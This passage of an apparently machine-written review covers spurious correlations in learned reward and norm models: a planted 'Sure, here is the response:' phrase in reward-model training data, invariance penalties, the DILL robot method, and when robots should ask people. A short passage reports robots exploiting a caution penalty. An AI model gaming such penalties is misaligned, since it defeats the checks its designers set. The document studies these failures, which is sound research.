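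They also planted a spurious correlate. The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, but 30% of each in the test data. Compared with a model trained on clean data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on the main test sets, and the factored model lost 1.7.

The objective does not explain this large difference well. A spurious correlate predicts the label in training, and the adversary pushes such features out of the non-causal part. Since the decoder still needs the information, training tends to move a correlate such as the planted phrase or a rug into the causal part. Only the penalty on stored information counteracts this, and it penalises a true cause in the same way.

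The results fit this reading. InfoRM, an earlier method that uses such a penalty without the split, lost only 4.0 points in the planted test, so most of the protection may come from compression, which should favour whichever feature predicts best. In that test, the model could predict the label from the content of the answers or from a phrase that was right 80% of the time. A rug that matches the label more often than the vase reading does would be a much harder case.

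### Penalising what varies between sources

An older idea relies on spurious correlations often varying between environments. If the rug matches the label 98% of the time in one home and 80% in another, while the vase reading is right 95% of the time in both, the difference marks the rug as suspect. Ovinnikov and Buhmann applied this principle to the discriminator in adversarial imitation in 2023.

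They took their penalty from earlier work on invariant risk minimisation. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor w, fixed at 1, and measures how much the loss L in each source e would change if w changed slightly:

penalty = (∂Lₑ / ∂w)², evaluated at w = 1

The penalty is zero if rescaling the output would not improve it in any source. For the two homes, a model that uses only the rug does best overall with a weight of 2.09, which corresponds to the rug being right 89% of the time. That weight is too low for the first home and too high for the second. The derivative is 2.09 × (0.89 − 0.98) = −0.19 in the first and +0.19 in the second, so each home adds a penalty of about 0.035. A model that uses only the vase reading has a derivative of zero in both.

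The rug would also have no penalty if it matched the label 98% of the time in both homes. The method therefore needs sources in which the correlate's reliability differs, which Ovinnikov and Buhmann state as an assumption. Reliability can differ because researchers pool demonstrations from several experts, or because the discriminator also trains on behaviour from many earlier versions of the learner.

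The results on simulated walking robots fit the second explanation. With a learning algorithm that stores old behaviour, the penalty raised the four-legged Ant's return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the experts' 4,304. With an algorithm that learns only from its latest behaviour, the Ant barely moved with or without the penalty, scoring 26 and 18. Returns varied widely between runs, with a spread of 1,835 for the unpenalised Ant in the first comparison.

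However, these tasks contained no planted correlate. A more standard penalty that only smooths the discriminator also raised the Ant's return, to 3,292, and beat the invariance penalty on one of the other robots. Some of the gain probably came from restraining an overconfident discriminator, whatever features it used. Ovinnikov and Buhmann call the results preliminary.

### Predicting what scenes have in common

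In 2026, Kim and colleagues introduced DILL, a two-stage method for training robot policies to predict a description of the near future that leaves out how the scene looks.

First, they train two video encoders on about 158,000 recorded robot trajectories, altered by changing the viewpoint, background, camera or image quality. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different alterations. The domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips under the same alteration. A further loss term discourages the two outputs from carrying the same information. This resembles the contrastive training that separated harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes, except that it sorts clips by content and appearance.

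In the second stage, the policy takes the current image and the instruction and learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames. It also forms a description of the present, and training pushes this description to be independent of the domain encoder's output. The policy chooses its actions from the prediction and the description, and the robot does not need the encoders once it is in use.

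DILL uses altered examples to train the encoders and pretrain the policy, but nobody has to edit the demonstrations of the task at hand or add labels to them.

When the test swapped the tasks' camera views, success rose from 0 to 0.58 and the shortcut score fell from 0.73 to 0.05. A version that predicted an ordinary description of the future, with content and appearance mixed, still had a success rate of 0 and a shortcut score of 0.65. The choice of prediction target therefore matters more than the use of prediction itself.

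On a benchmark that changes the camera, lighting, background and image noise, DILL succeeded in 69.1% of attempts, compared with 57.7% for the best competing policy. When Kim and colleagues trained their base policy on the same altered data without the new objectives, it reached 38.2%, so varied data alone was not enough in this case.

On the unchanged version of the benchmark, DILL reached 81.6%, while two competitors exceeded 95%. Kim and colleagues discuss invariance as a possible reason, since cues from the scene help when the scene stays the same. But the base policy trained on the altered data reached only 82.0%, so most of the gap seems to come from the underlying policy rather than DILL's objectives.

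In a real-robot test, the researchers swapped the pairing of target colour and camera position. The base policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and DILL in 80.2%. A variant that described the present instead of predicting the future did about as well on this test, at 83.3%, but slightly worse when the lighting or background changed.

DILL assumes that designers know which kinds of variation are irrelevant. Viewpoint and image noise are safe choices, but Kim and colleagues note that a background pattern can be a spurious cue in one setting and part of the task in another. This matters particularly for norms, because an encoder trained to ignore floors would discard a line that people may not cross, and one trained to ignore rooms would discard the information needed to apply a rule about the operating theatre. The method also handles only visual variation, and Kim and colleagues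 list demonstrators' styles among the biases it does not address.

### When the rug and the vase come apart

A robot can still meet a case its training did not settle, such as a vase on the bare floor when all the training vases stood on rugs. It can stop and ask a person, or treat the doubtful act as forbidden.

To do either, the robot has to recognize when it is uncertain. Suppose it keeps the rug and the vase reading as separate predictors and asks whenever they disagree. They disagree on 68 of every 1,000 steps in rooms like those in training, and on half of all steps after the owner rearranges the furniture so that half of the steps are on a rug. Each answer settles one case and adds a training example in which the rug is usually wrong. By the same arithmetic as for the counterfactual pairs, about 34 answers would bring the rug's share below 95%, and the robot would collect them within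 about 70 steps of the rearrangement.

A caution rule needs no answers. The robot avoids any step that either predictor flags:

| Rule, after the furniture moves | Violations missed | Harmless steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rug | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the vase reading | 5% | 5% |
| Avoid the step if either flags it | 2.5% | 52.5% |

For a robot that would otherwise have relied on the rug as its cue, caution removes nearly all the misses with almost no added loss. But the robot then avoids half the floor, and because it never steps on an empty rug, it never learns that the rug is harmless. Asking lets it find out without a violation. Suppose a miss has a loss of 9, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and the step is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. The expected loss is 0.5 for avoiding the step and 4.5 for taking it, so a question is worth asking if the interruption has a loss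 below 0.5.

In real norm models, the cues are rarely so clearly separated. A designer can train several models and have the robot ask when they disagree, but if all of them have learned to rely on the rug, the robot will step on the vase without asking.

The experimental evidence for asking people is encouraging but limited. In CoinRun, an agent collected more coins after a person chose between two candidate goals for it. Asking an expert to choose between causal masks worked in simple control tasks but failed in Atari games. Hwang and colleagues suggest asking for a reason only when the answer is likely to provide the most causal information, but they leave this to future work.

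Caution can also fail when an agent optimises against it. When Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving familiar states, the robots exploited the penalty and behaved worse. Minimax regret training seeks out the rare cases where cue and cause no longer occur together, but it needs a reward that is already correct in those cases. A person's answer can supply that reward, so a robot benefits more from caution if it waits for the answer before acting than if it takes another route.
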